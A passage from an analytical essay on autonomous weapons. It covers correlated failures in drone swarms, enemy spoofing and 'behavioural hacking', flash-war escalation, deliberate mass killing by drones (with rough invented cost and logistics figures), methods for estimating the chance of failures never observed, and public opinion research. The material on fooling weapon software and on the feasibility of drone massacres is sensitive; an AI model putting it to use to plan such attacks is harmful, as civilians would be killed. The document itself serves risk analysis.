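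1,000 × 0.01 = 10

and the usual spread around it, the standard deviation, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3

A typical attack wrongly kills about 7 to 13 people. Only one or two attacks in 1,000 would wrongly kill more than 20. A commander can at least plan for deaths in this range, terrible as that is.

Now let the drones have no individual faults but one fault in common, with a 1 percent chance of showing itself during the attack. It rains, for example, and the software takes folded umbrellas for rifles. Every drone runs the same software, so every drone makes the same mistake and kills somebody with an umbrella. The average is

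0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

The expected number of deaths has not changed, but 99 attacks in 100 now kill nobody wrongly and the other kills 1,000 people. The spread has grown from about 3 to about 100. Anyone who compared the two swarms by expected harm alone would think they were equally dangerous.

A real swarm would have faults of both kinds. A number between 0 and 1, ρ (the Greek letter rho), can describe how strongly any two drones' errors go together, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for a fault that they all share:

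spread = √(9.9 × (1 + 999ρ))

Even a ρ of 0.01 raises the spread to more than 10, over three times its value with independent errors. A correlation that weak would be almost impossible to notice in a test with a few drones, but it matters a great deal in a swarm of 1,000.

This is common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many machines fail together, as happened at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. As Scharre describes it, the plant could cope with an earthquake, a loss of power or ordinary flooding. The earthquake cut off the outside power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which came over the 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Having so many generators added little safety because one wave could reach nearly all of them. Software creates the same problem, because copying a program also copies its flaws. Scharre contrasts this with soldiers, who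 make many mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once.

Requiring human approval for each strike would limit the disaster. Suppose 50 operators each watch 20 drones, and when the umbrella fault appears, each operator wrongly approves two strikes before somebody works out what is happening and halts the swarm. Then 100 people would die instead of 1,000. If one small team approved the strikes one at a time and stopped after the fifth mistake, five people would die.

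Human approval helps less with independent errors, because there is no pattern to notice and the operators can save only the people whose cases they judge correctly. If they catch half the mistakes, the expected deaths fall from 10 to five. With these figures, they would cut deaths in the disaster by nine-tenths or more. Scharre makes the same point, without giving figures, when he says that a person in the loop separates each attack from the next.

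The limit fails if the operators make the same mistake as the machine. All 50 of them might believe a blurred picture labelled "rifle", much as the Patriot's crew believed their screen. An army can also limit the loss without approving individual strikes, for example by sending 100 drones at a time and checking the results before sending more, or by using software from several makers so that one flaw would not affect the whole swarm. Some of the danger in Case B therefore comes from releasing so many identical machines at once rather than from autonomy itself. Case A has a built-in limit, although each of its ten mistakes could hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard.

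### When an enemy looks for the fault

The umbrella fault appeared only when it rained, but an enemy can search for a fault like it, keep it secret and choose when to use it. Engineers at a power station do not have this problem, because nobody there is normally trying to make the reactor fail.

An enemy might break into the software, as two hackers did in 2015 when they showed they could remotely take over the steering and brakes of cars on the road. An enemy might also feed the weapon false signals. In Case A, a transmitter on a raft next to a neutral ferry could imitate a naval radar. The easiest method is what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, which means exploiting the weapon's predictable behaviour. Once the armed men in Case B know that the drones attack people carrying rifles, they can hide their own rifles and hand out others in a district they want punished.

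Image-recognition software can fail in ways people would not expect. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which neural networks (programs that learn from examples) classified images that look to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Such programs have improved a great deal since then, but being better at recognising ordinary objects does not necessarily make them hard to fool. A pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every other drone running the same software.

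Software can become less accurate even when the enemy isn't trying to disrupt it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that this happens as a war moves away from the conditions in which engineers trained the software, for example when an army changes its uniforms. The paper argues for stricter regulation and relies mostly on made-up scenarios, but this point is modest and hard to dispute.

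For an army, the worst result of manipulation would be mass fratricide, in which its own weapons attack its own troops. A soldier who heard an order over the radio to attack friendly forces would probably take it for a clumsy trick, but a machine that accepted the order as genuine would carry it out. Scharre thinks it would be strange to leave out the radio to prevent this, because malicious software could still get in during maintenance, perhaps from a USB stick, and the army would have no way of regaining control.

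### Escalation between opposing machines

A weapon can cause a disaster by hitting the kind of target it was built to hit. Launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force, because nobody can recover it. But a reusable drone could patrol a disputed area while two countries are close to war but not yet fighting. If the drone is fully autonomous, it may find and destroy a genuine enemy radar, starting a war that neither government had decided on. Scharre calls this unintended escalation.

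The danger grows when both sides have such machines. Suppose two navies program their drones to answer each attack with two of their own, and each reply takes two seconds. One stray shot brings two in return, then four, then eight. By the tenth reply, after twenty seconds, one side is launching 1,024 attacks at once, if it has that many weapons. If each attack brought fewer than one reply on average, the exchange would soon die out. Neither navy can calculate in advance whether an exchange would grow or die out, because neither will show the other its software.

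Scharre calls the result a "flash war", after the flash crash on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. According to FOW's trade-press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of American share prices, between 2.32 and 2.45 pm. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sales, and prices fell quickly. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers then came back and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51.

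CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the pause gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own system, but slides from the American regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The causes of the crash remain in dispute. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and Scharre thinks that several causes combined. There is better evidence that a brief pause for everyone stopped the crash. However, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee warned that five seconds might not be enough if important news broke at the same time.

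War differs from a stock market in several ways, most of which make it more dangerous. An exchange can halt all trading, but no authority above the armies can stop both sides at once, and the side that pauses first may lose its weapons to the other. A telephone call may not help either. In 1983, when Soviet computers wrongly reported five incoming American missiles, Moscow had a hotline to Washington. But as Scharre says, the Americans would have denied a real attack too, so Moscow would have learned very little from a denial. A falling market can also recover as low prices attract buyers, whereas governments that suffer casualties are tempted to retaliate. Finally, exchanges can cancel trades that were clearly mistakes, but a mistaken attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

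Other differences make a flash war less likely to run out of control. Drones have to fly to their targets, which takes longer than sending an order to an exchange, and they run out of ammunition. Governments would still have to decide whether to send more. If the first clash destroyed only machines over open sea, they might find it fairly easy to back down. The more realistic fear is therefore a short, destructive clash that leaves frightened leaders little time to decide what to do next. The Patriot is a small example of how a machine can provoke a person. Soon after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 on the same side, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. Nobody died. If one of the munitions in Case A hit a neutral country's frigate, escalation could easily kill more people than the hit itself.

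### Killing many people on purpose

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more worried about autonomous weapons that work as intended. He argues that they could become weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise each one. A massacre with rifles needs many killers, some of whom may refuse, and 10,000 piloted drones need many pilots. If the drones select their own targets, a small group can launch them, and the number of people it can kill depends mainly on how many drones it can buy. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the drones would leave buildings standing, and the group could program them to kill only men of fighting age or people wearing a certain kind of clothing.

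Sceptics of this argument point to cost, logistics and defences. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an armed drone with a camera and a small computer costs $1,000, and one in ten kills somebody. An attacker who wants to kill 1,000 people needs 10,000 drones, which cost $10 million. Few terrorist groups could afford this, but almost any government could. A government that wants to kill civilians already has artillery and machine guns, though, and may find them cheaper. The drones would give the biggest advantage to an attacker who has money but few willing fighters, or who wants to choose the victims or hide who was responsible.

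Logistics are a more serious obstacle than people who make this argument usually allow. Small drones have a short range (three to five kilometres for the Ukrainian quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account), so the attacker would have to bring thousands of them close to the town, then charge, arm and launch them without anyone interfering. If one person can prepare and launch 30 drones an hour, 10,000 drones take about 333 hours of work, or an eight-hour day for about 40 people. That would make the attack quite conspicuous. But 40 people are still few for an attack that kills 1,000, and they could automate some of the work.

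People could defend themselves by shooting at the drones, hanging nets or staying behind closed doors. Jamming would be less useful than it is against piloted drones because there would be no pilot's signal to block. Defences would help soldiers who expect an attack more than a crowd in a market with no chance to prepare, so the first attack on a town would probably be the deadliest. Scharre doubts that armies have much need for fully autonomous weapons against people. Attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot, he says, and machine guns made massed charges ineffective long ago. These are good reasons for an army not to buy such weapons for ordinary battles, but they would not discourage somebody who wanted to kill civilians.

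The term "weapon of mass destruction" is misleading if it suggests something like a nuclear bomb. On the same assumptions, killing 100,000 people would take a million drones, a billion dollars and more than 4,000 people launching drones for a day. Only a state could do that, and it would have trouble hiding the preparations. A massacre of hundreds or a few thousand people seems much more feasible. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons are almost certainly less hazardous than nuclear weapons but could spread to more governments and groups, including some with little interest in safety.

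### Size, reversibility and intent

Nobody can reverse a death, so the outcomes differ in whether people can stop the harm from growing and repair anything afterwards. The sizes below are based on the invented figures for the two cases and the massacre.

| Outcome | Possible size | What people can still stop or repair | Accident or intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors by individual weapons | About 10 deaths in Case B | The army can compensate families and correct faults before the next attack | Accident |
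| One fault in every weapon | 1,000 deaths in Case B, or ten wrong ships in Case A | Nothing until the attack ends, after which the army can withdraw the weapon | Accident |
| Manipulation by an enemy | As large as a shared fault, perhaps among the army's own troops | The army can repair the flaw once it finds it, but the enemy may use it again first | An accident for the army, but intended by the enemy |
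| Escalation | Anything from one lost drone to a war | Governments can stop it, though each death makes this harder | Usually accident |
| Deliberate mass killing | Hundreds or thousands of deaths, or more with a state's resources | Police and armies can seize drones, but nobody can recall a design once it has spread | Intent |

Keeping a person in the loop helps most when one fault affects many weapons, because a single alert operator can stop all of them. It also helps against escalation if the person has enough time to think. It does very little to prevent deliberate mass killing, because the person who approves each strike may want the victims dead. Requiring approval could at most force the attacker to recruit more people, and only if the manufacturer had made the approval step hard to remove from the drones.

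## Estimating the chance of events that have never happened

In the hypothetical rescue of the town, the army could send its swarm if the chance of a terrible failure was 2 percent, but not if it was 3 percent. Nobody can work out that chance by counting past failures, because there have been none. An army can still count how often a weapon has worked, and a long enough record without failures gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate.

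### What a clean record can show

Suppose a weapon fails on a fraction *p* of its missions, and the result of one mission has no effect on the next. The chance that it completes *n* missions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual ceiling is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon completes 300 test missions without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 100, or three divided by the number of missions. The true rate could be higher, but a weapon that failed more often would have had less than about a 5 percent chance of passing every test. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no complications, and said that it works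 for more than 30 cases.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an army needs about 30,000 missions without a failure. At ten test missions a day, that takes more than eight years. If the weapon fails once, the engineers have to repair the fault and start counting again, because the repaired software is a different program. Stronger claims are impractical to test. Strigini (2025), a specialist in software reliability, recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Bev Littlewood questioned a claim that Airbus's computerised flight controls had a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Testing alone could support that figure only after three billion flights without such a failure.

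Weaker claims take fewer trials to support. In the rescue, the expected number of lives saved stays at or above the threshold of 30 if the chance of the terrible failure is at most 2.4 percent, and 125 rehearsals without that failure would be enough to support that claim. An army could conceivably run 125 rehearsals, though it could not easily include a real militia and a town full of frightened people.

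The upper bound also depends on what counts as one test. Suppose the army rehearses with 30 swarms of a thousand drones each. If the danger is a fault that all the drones share, such as mistaking umbrellas for rifles, the drones in a swarm will pass or fail together, so the army has only 30 tests and the upper bound is about 1 in 10. If the drones failed independently, each of the 30,000 flights would count as a test, and the upper bound would be about 1 in 10,000 per drone.

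The best estimate of a failure rate is lower than the upper bound, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when nothing has gone wrong, which after 300 clean missions is 1 in 750 instead of 1 in 100. They imagine a hospital that changes how it treats sepsis, where about 1 case in 100 had previously ended in an avoidable death. After 50 patients with no avoidable deaths, the new treatment looks worse than the old one if judged by the upper bound of 6 percent, but slightly better if judged by the best estimate of 0.8 percent. Comparing a new weapon's upper bound with an old weapon's average is the same mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire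 in later calculations and conclude that it is better to be "candid than conservative". The upper bound is still the right figure for judging how high a failure rate would be consistent with the tests.

### How small chances add up

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low, and for a single mission it is. Over *N* missions, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p*, the chance of a disaster on each mission, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5 percent over 1,000 missions and 63 percent over 10,000. An army that launches 20 missions a day would reach 10,000 in 500 days. A commander might reasonably ignore the risk on a single mission, but the minister who buys the weapon is responsible for the total risk across all missions.

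Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, distinguish the risk of a particular event from the aggregated risk of one or more systems over a longer time and a wider area. They are engineers who apply ideas from self-driving cars to defence systems, and they argue that some aggregated figure is necessary because nobody can list every event that might happen in an open environment. But an aggregated figure can hide a high risk in particular conditions. A swarm that nearly always flies in dry weather might make very few mistakes on average but intolerably many in the rain.

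The formula for many missions also assumes that failures are independent. If the only danger is a flaw shared by all missions, the chance of at least one failure stays at 1 in 10,000 however many missions the army flies, but if the flaw exists, every mission fails.

### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule requires tests that are independent and representative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) strictly defines representative tests as those in which each situation occurs with the same probability as in real use. Engineers can sometimes come close to this for a machine that does one job in a stable environment. In war, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, and the enemy can change them.

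Suppose a combination of radio signals makes the munitions in Case A attack the wrong ship, and this combination occurs by chance once in 10,000 missions. An enemy who discovers it can transmit it every time. The failure rate rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%, although the weapon hasn't changed. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, admits that it is increasingly hard for operators to predict how such systems will perform against an enemy who adapts. Hall was an analyst for the US Joint Staff and wants more autonomy in the armed forces, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

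Tests can also be easier than war for ordinary reasons. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes the trials of Aegis, the American system for defending ships against air attack. Mock threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test area tipped off the crews that something was about to happen. Congress's auditors also found that the version the navy tested differed from the one it put on ships.

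A weapon may fail because soldiers use it for longer than its designers expected. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The Patriot's computer had a timing error that got worse the longer it ran. Ding recounts that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they thought operators would restart the computer often enough. Passing any number of tests with frequent restarts would have revealed very little about the chance of failure after a long run.

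Braun and colleagues note that a defence system can take decades to develop, so an army may use it in a very different security situation from the one its designers assumed. Updating the software keeps the system current but makes its earlier record weaker evidence of how it will behave. If engineers retrain the drones in Case B after 10,000 clean flights, some of that record may still be relevant, but they can't simply add the old flights to the new ones.

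Making the tests independent is no easier. If an army repeats much the same test, a weapon that passes once will probably pass again, and 30,000 tests may contain little more information than a few dozen. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem for a nuclear power plant's protection system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They found that assuming independence can make the results "extremely optimistic", since bad software may be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Developers can weaken the evidence further by adjusting a program until it passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), on programs that sort things into two groups, treats such adjustment as a realistic starting assumption.

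Statisticians can allow for some of these doubts. Bayesian methods start with a belief about how reliable the software is and revise it as test results come in. Salako and Zhao include doubt about independence in the starting belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the chance of future operation without failure across a collection of Bayesian inference problems and report the lowest result. This is more honest than assuming independence, but it cannot make up for tests that left out the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

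### Other places to look for a number

If testing is not enough, an army can look at how often similar systems have failed. The group of similar cases is called a reference class, and the estimated failure rate depends on which cases it includes. In the 2003 Iraq war, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent. Ding also counts the F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery and gets three in 12, or 25 percent. Neither figure is the chance that a Patriot will attack a friendly aircraft on a given day, since the batteries spent most of their time not firing. The Patriot's record is also a poor guide to how often a thousand drones searching for armed people would fail.

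An estimate can combine a reference class with tests, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests for self-driving cars. An engineer asks what share of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults over long use, then lowers that share a little in case the records are unreliable. Simulated driving without failures then raises the engineer's confidence before road tests begin. There may be enough similar systems to start this way with anti-radar munitions, but there are hardly any for armed swarms in towns.

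Ding's study, published in the Texas National Security Review, is the most detailed recent attempt to learn from military software accidents. He compares four American cases, using official investigations, declassified documents and interviews with people who built or tested the systems:

- In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. An engineer had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the designers left it out.
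- The Patriot accidents in 2003 followed exercises that had already revealed problems in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.
- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about which station was steering the ship.
- During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, software for scheduling flights struggled with the load, and its developers fixed it within 12 hours with help from the people using it.

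Ding concludes that accidents become more likely when soldiers and sailors can comment on software only at the end of its development. By then, it is too expensive to change the basic design. The Kabul software's developers, by contrast, had worked with its users throughout. He accepts that complexity and poor training also contributed to the accidents, but argues that decisions made years earlier often explain why a system was so complex or so hard to use.

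His evidence shows how accidents happen but is little help in estimating how often. He chose well-known accidents and one success, all American, so we can't calculate an accident rate from them. The success was a single operation in which a mistake would have been less deadly than a missile launched at the wrong aircraft. None of the four cases involved a fully autonomous weapon. The study could still change an estimate for a particular weapon. For example, if the people who will launch the swarm first see its controls a month before delivery, that is a reason to expect more trouble than the contractor's figures imply.

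Accident records are also biased because investigators may not look at the designers. The official report on the Vincennes is 153 pages long and refers to the captain more than 70 times, but Ding points out that it never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

Engineers can also use a fault tree to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They work backwards from the accident through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose that a drone attacks a bystander only if its camera misidentifies him and a separate safety check fails to catch the mistake. If each fault has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if smoke causes both faults, the chance of both could be as high as 1 in 100. Fault trees are useful for finding such shared causes. However, they cannot include a combination of faults that nobody has thought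 of, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with such a combination.

Somebody usually has to estimate the missing figures by judgement. In expert elicitation, people who know the system give probabilities or ranges, preferably separately at first, and explain their reasons. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that engineers worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on, and that risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed estimates from experts. Such estimates are still judgements, even when they are written to two decimal places.

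In war games, officers play both sides, and simulated drones can face tricks that their designers never considered. Hall recommends more simulation and experiments for this reason. The games are most useful for discovering failures that engineers can then add to the fault tree and test. If the swarm attacks its own side in three games out of ten, the real chance may not be 30 percent, because the organisers picked the situations, perhaps for their difficulty, and the players knew that nobody would die.

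### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A contractor who combines all these methods may arrive at a very small number. There is then another problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. The argument might contain a mistake, and the chance of that is usually much greater than one in a billion. The full calculation is

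P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The second part of the sum is then 1 in 1,000,000, so the chance of disaster is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some flaws are in the arithmetic, as when two teams used different units and lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999. Others are in the model. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.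 The underlying theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity helps keep it warm.

Some people feared that particle colliders might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. We can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from this number, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger.

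The same applies, on a smaller scale, to a weapon. Suppose an analysis of Case B gives a 1 in a million chance of a mass killing of bystanders per attack (these figures are invented). If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis has missed something important, and a 1 in 100 chance of the mass killing if it has, the total is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If the analysis had given a chance of 1 in 20, the same correction would barely have changed the total.

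A mistake in an estimate near 50 percent could as easily have made it too high as too low, but if an estimate is one in a million, the true chance can be far higher and only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This reply does not apply to a thousand armed drones, which have an obvious way of killing people.

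The method's weakest part is the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, because that number is almost pure guesswork. In the example for Case B, changing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the total chance of disaster from about 100 in a million to two in a million. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for producing a better one.

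Another team can reduce the uncertainty by repeating the calculation, or by trying to show that the weapon is dangerous while the first team defends it. A second argument helps most if it does not depend on the first. If the munitions in Case A carry enough fuel for only 100 kilometres, they cannot hit a harbour 300 kilometres away, even if the targeting analysis is entirely wrong. Engineers can also check whether their model correctly predicts smaller, more common errors. If it predicts ten misidentifications in an exercise and there are 60, nobody should trust its estimate of the chance of a massacre.

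### A bound, a range or no number

An upper bound is appropriate when the weapon completed its tests without a failure and the tests closely resembled the intended use. In Case A, this may be possible. After 300 such tests, a navy could claim that a munition attacks the wrong kind of radar in at most about 1 in 100 missions, provided that it uses the same software in similar waters and nobody imitates a target. The bound no longer applies if a commander ignores these conditions. In Strigini's experience, people who set out such an argument formally often find that they have to make a more modest claim, but can then support it.

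When several methods give different estimates and each has some evidence behind it, a range is more honest than a single figure. Suppose the drones from Case B wrongly attack 1 actor in 200 in a staged town, but 1 in 20 when other officers try to deceive them. The average would describe neither situation. It is better to report both rates, say what caused the difference, and ask how hard the real enemy is likely to try to deceive the drones.

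Nobody can responsibly give the probability that an enemy will find a shared fault in the swarm within a month, or that two countries' drones will start a war. Braun and colleagues call the risk from external threats "extremely hard to calculate", but insist that it still belongs in the decision. An official should leave such probabilities blank rather than enter zero, and can still report how the disaster would happen, how many people it could kill and whether anyone could stop it. Ministers can then use a decision rule that does not need a probability.

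*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore worries that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk. That is a good reason for an army to measure what it can, such as how often a sensor confuses two radars. But it would be a mistake to treat these measurements as estimates of the chance of a disaster that the tests could not have produced.

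## How fear of unknown events shapes public judgement

Even without a good estimate, most people will form some idea of how dangerous a new weapon is. They base it on the kind of danger it seems to be, the stories they know and what they already think of machines. Psychologists have studied all these influences, though much of their research concerns nuclear power, disease or medical advice. Researchers have repeated some of these studies with autonomous weapons, but the rest apply to them only by inference.

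### Dread and the unknown

From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from nuclear reactors to bicycles, on qualities such as how new they were and how well people could control them. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic showed that two dimensions accounted for most of the correlation between these ratings. One is dread, which is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The other is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Reactor accidents score high on both dimensions, handguns only on dread, and bicycles on neither.

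The more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. If the hazard is also unfamiliar, one small accident can alarm them. A train crash may kill many people without changing people's opinion of trains, because they understand them. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but people took it as a sign that engineers did not understand their own reactors and that worse accidents might follow.

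People would probably find Case B (the drone swarm in a town) both dreadful and unfamiliar. Nobody can call the swarm back, it could kill a thousand people, and the townspeople have not agreed to its use. It is also new, and nobody can see what its software is doing. Case A (the anti-radar munitions at sea) is about as unfamiliar but probably less dreadful, since few people imagine themselves aboard a warship.

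These are only guesses, because the main surveys and experiments on autonomous weapons did not ask people to rate the weapons on Slovic's scales. The two dimensions also describe averages over many people, so they explain why the public fears reactors more than bicycles much better than they explain why one person fears reactors more than another does.

### Ignoring the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term probability neglect for reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1 percent to $18 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the answer rose only from $7 to $10 over the same range.

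Someone who pictures a swarm of autonomous weapons hunting people through a town might be just as horrified by a 1 in 10,000 chance of a massacre as by a 1 in 100 chance. This is a plausible inference, but to test it, a researcher would have to vary the chance of a massacre and see whether people's answers changed. Experiments on autonomous weapons have instead varied how often the machine picks the wrong target, and many people changed their answers when that figure changed.

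### Memorable examples and science fiction

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. It works fairly well, because common things are usually easy to remember. But news reports and films make some rare things easy to remember too. Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in 1978 that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, though diseases actually killed roughly fifteen times as many.

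Hardly anyone has seen an autonomous weapon fail, so the examples people think of probably come from films such as *The Terminator*. Campaigners use such images too. The evidence is mixed on whether these films explain the opposition to autonomous weapons.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter doubted the claim early on. In *Beyond robopocalypticism* (2013), she pointed out that American films and television series portray armed robots in many ways, and that a robot uprising is only one of them. She asked why people kept returning to that story, and suspected that they were already worried about the ethics of autonomous killing. If so, the films would be giving them a way to express an existing fear.

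Carpenter also tested whether the campaigners' phrase "killer robots" was causing the fear. Some people read about a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and others about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". She found that the wording made no difference to their support. This is good evidence that the label does not create the fear, but weaker evidence about the influence of films, because somebody who reads "fully autonomous weapons" may still think of the Terminator.

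Kevin Young and Carpenter later tried to measure the influence of films more directly. They explain on Good Authority, a political science website, that people often claimed science fiction affected the debate over a ban, but hardly anybody had tested this. Their 2018 study, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, found that how much science fiction people watched predicted their attitudes. That does not prove the films changed anyone's mind, since people who already worry about armed robots may choose such films or remember them better. The effect may also vary between countries. Earlier research had rarely asked whether stories about these weapons resonate in different cultures, so Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States for *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*.

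### Distrust of machines

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does the job better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found in experiments that people became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than a human. People seem to forgive a human's error more easily than a machine's.

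They may have other reasons too. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka mention research on patients who prefer human doctors because they think a program cannot account for what is unusual about them. The same worry applies to the shopkeeper in Case B, who carries a rifle for a reason the drone cannot discover. But people do not always distrust algorithms. Germann and Merkle (2023) asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm to invest for them, with real money at stake, and found that they cared mainly about the returns.

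Of these habits, algorithm aversion has the best evidence from military decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies, six of which covered decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People did not want machines to make these decisions, partly because they think a machine lacks a complete mind. Unlike a fear of accidents, this objection does not depend on how well the machine performs.

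### The early polls

Public opinion matters legally as well as politically, because the Martens Clause, a provision in the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that a weapon most people find abhorrent violates the clause. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, accept that the clause gives the public a say, but criticise the design of many polls that try to measure public opinion.

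Carpenter's 2013 poll, one of the first on the subject, found that about 55 percent of American adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. Good Authority reports that most supporters hoped the weapons would protect American troops, although the serving soldiers in the survey did not agree that they would. Few supporters mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody suggested that the machines might commit fewer war crimes than people.

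Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that opposition to autonomous weapons depended heavily on context. Opposition weakened substantially when he described situations in which the weapons were militarily more useful than the alternatives.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had led people to think only about costs and benefits. He had not asked about moral concerns or unwanted side effects, so his study showed when people will set aside their moral concerns but not what those concerns are. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that a simple question also influences the answer, because it mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons. A pacifist,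 for example, would oppose a rifle as well as an autonomous weapon.

Both criticisms seem fair. A bare question cannot show what people object to, and an experiment that mentions only a weapon's advantages can measure only how much those advantages matter. Carpenter's point about side effects applies especially to unlikely disasters, which are among the side effects Horowitz left out.

The polling company Ipsos carried out the most frequently quoted poll in 2018 for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. The question distinguished fully autonomous weapons from existing drones. Of 18,795 people in 26 countries, 61 percent opposed using the autonomous weapons in war and 22 percent supported it. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* shows large differences between countries. In the United States 52 percent were opposed, in Israel 41 percent were on each side, and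 in India 50 percent were in favour and 37 percent opposed.

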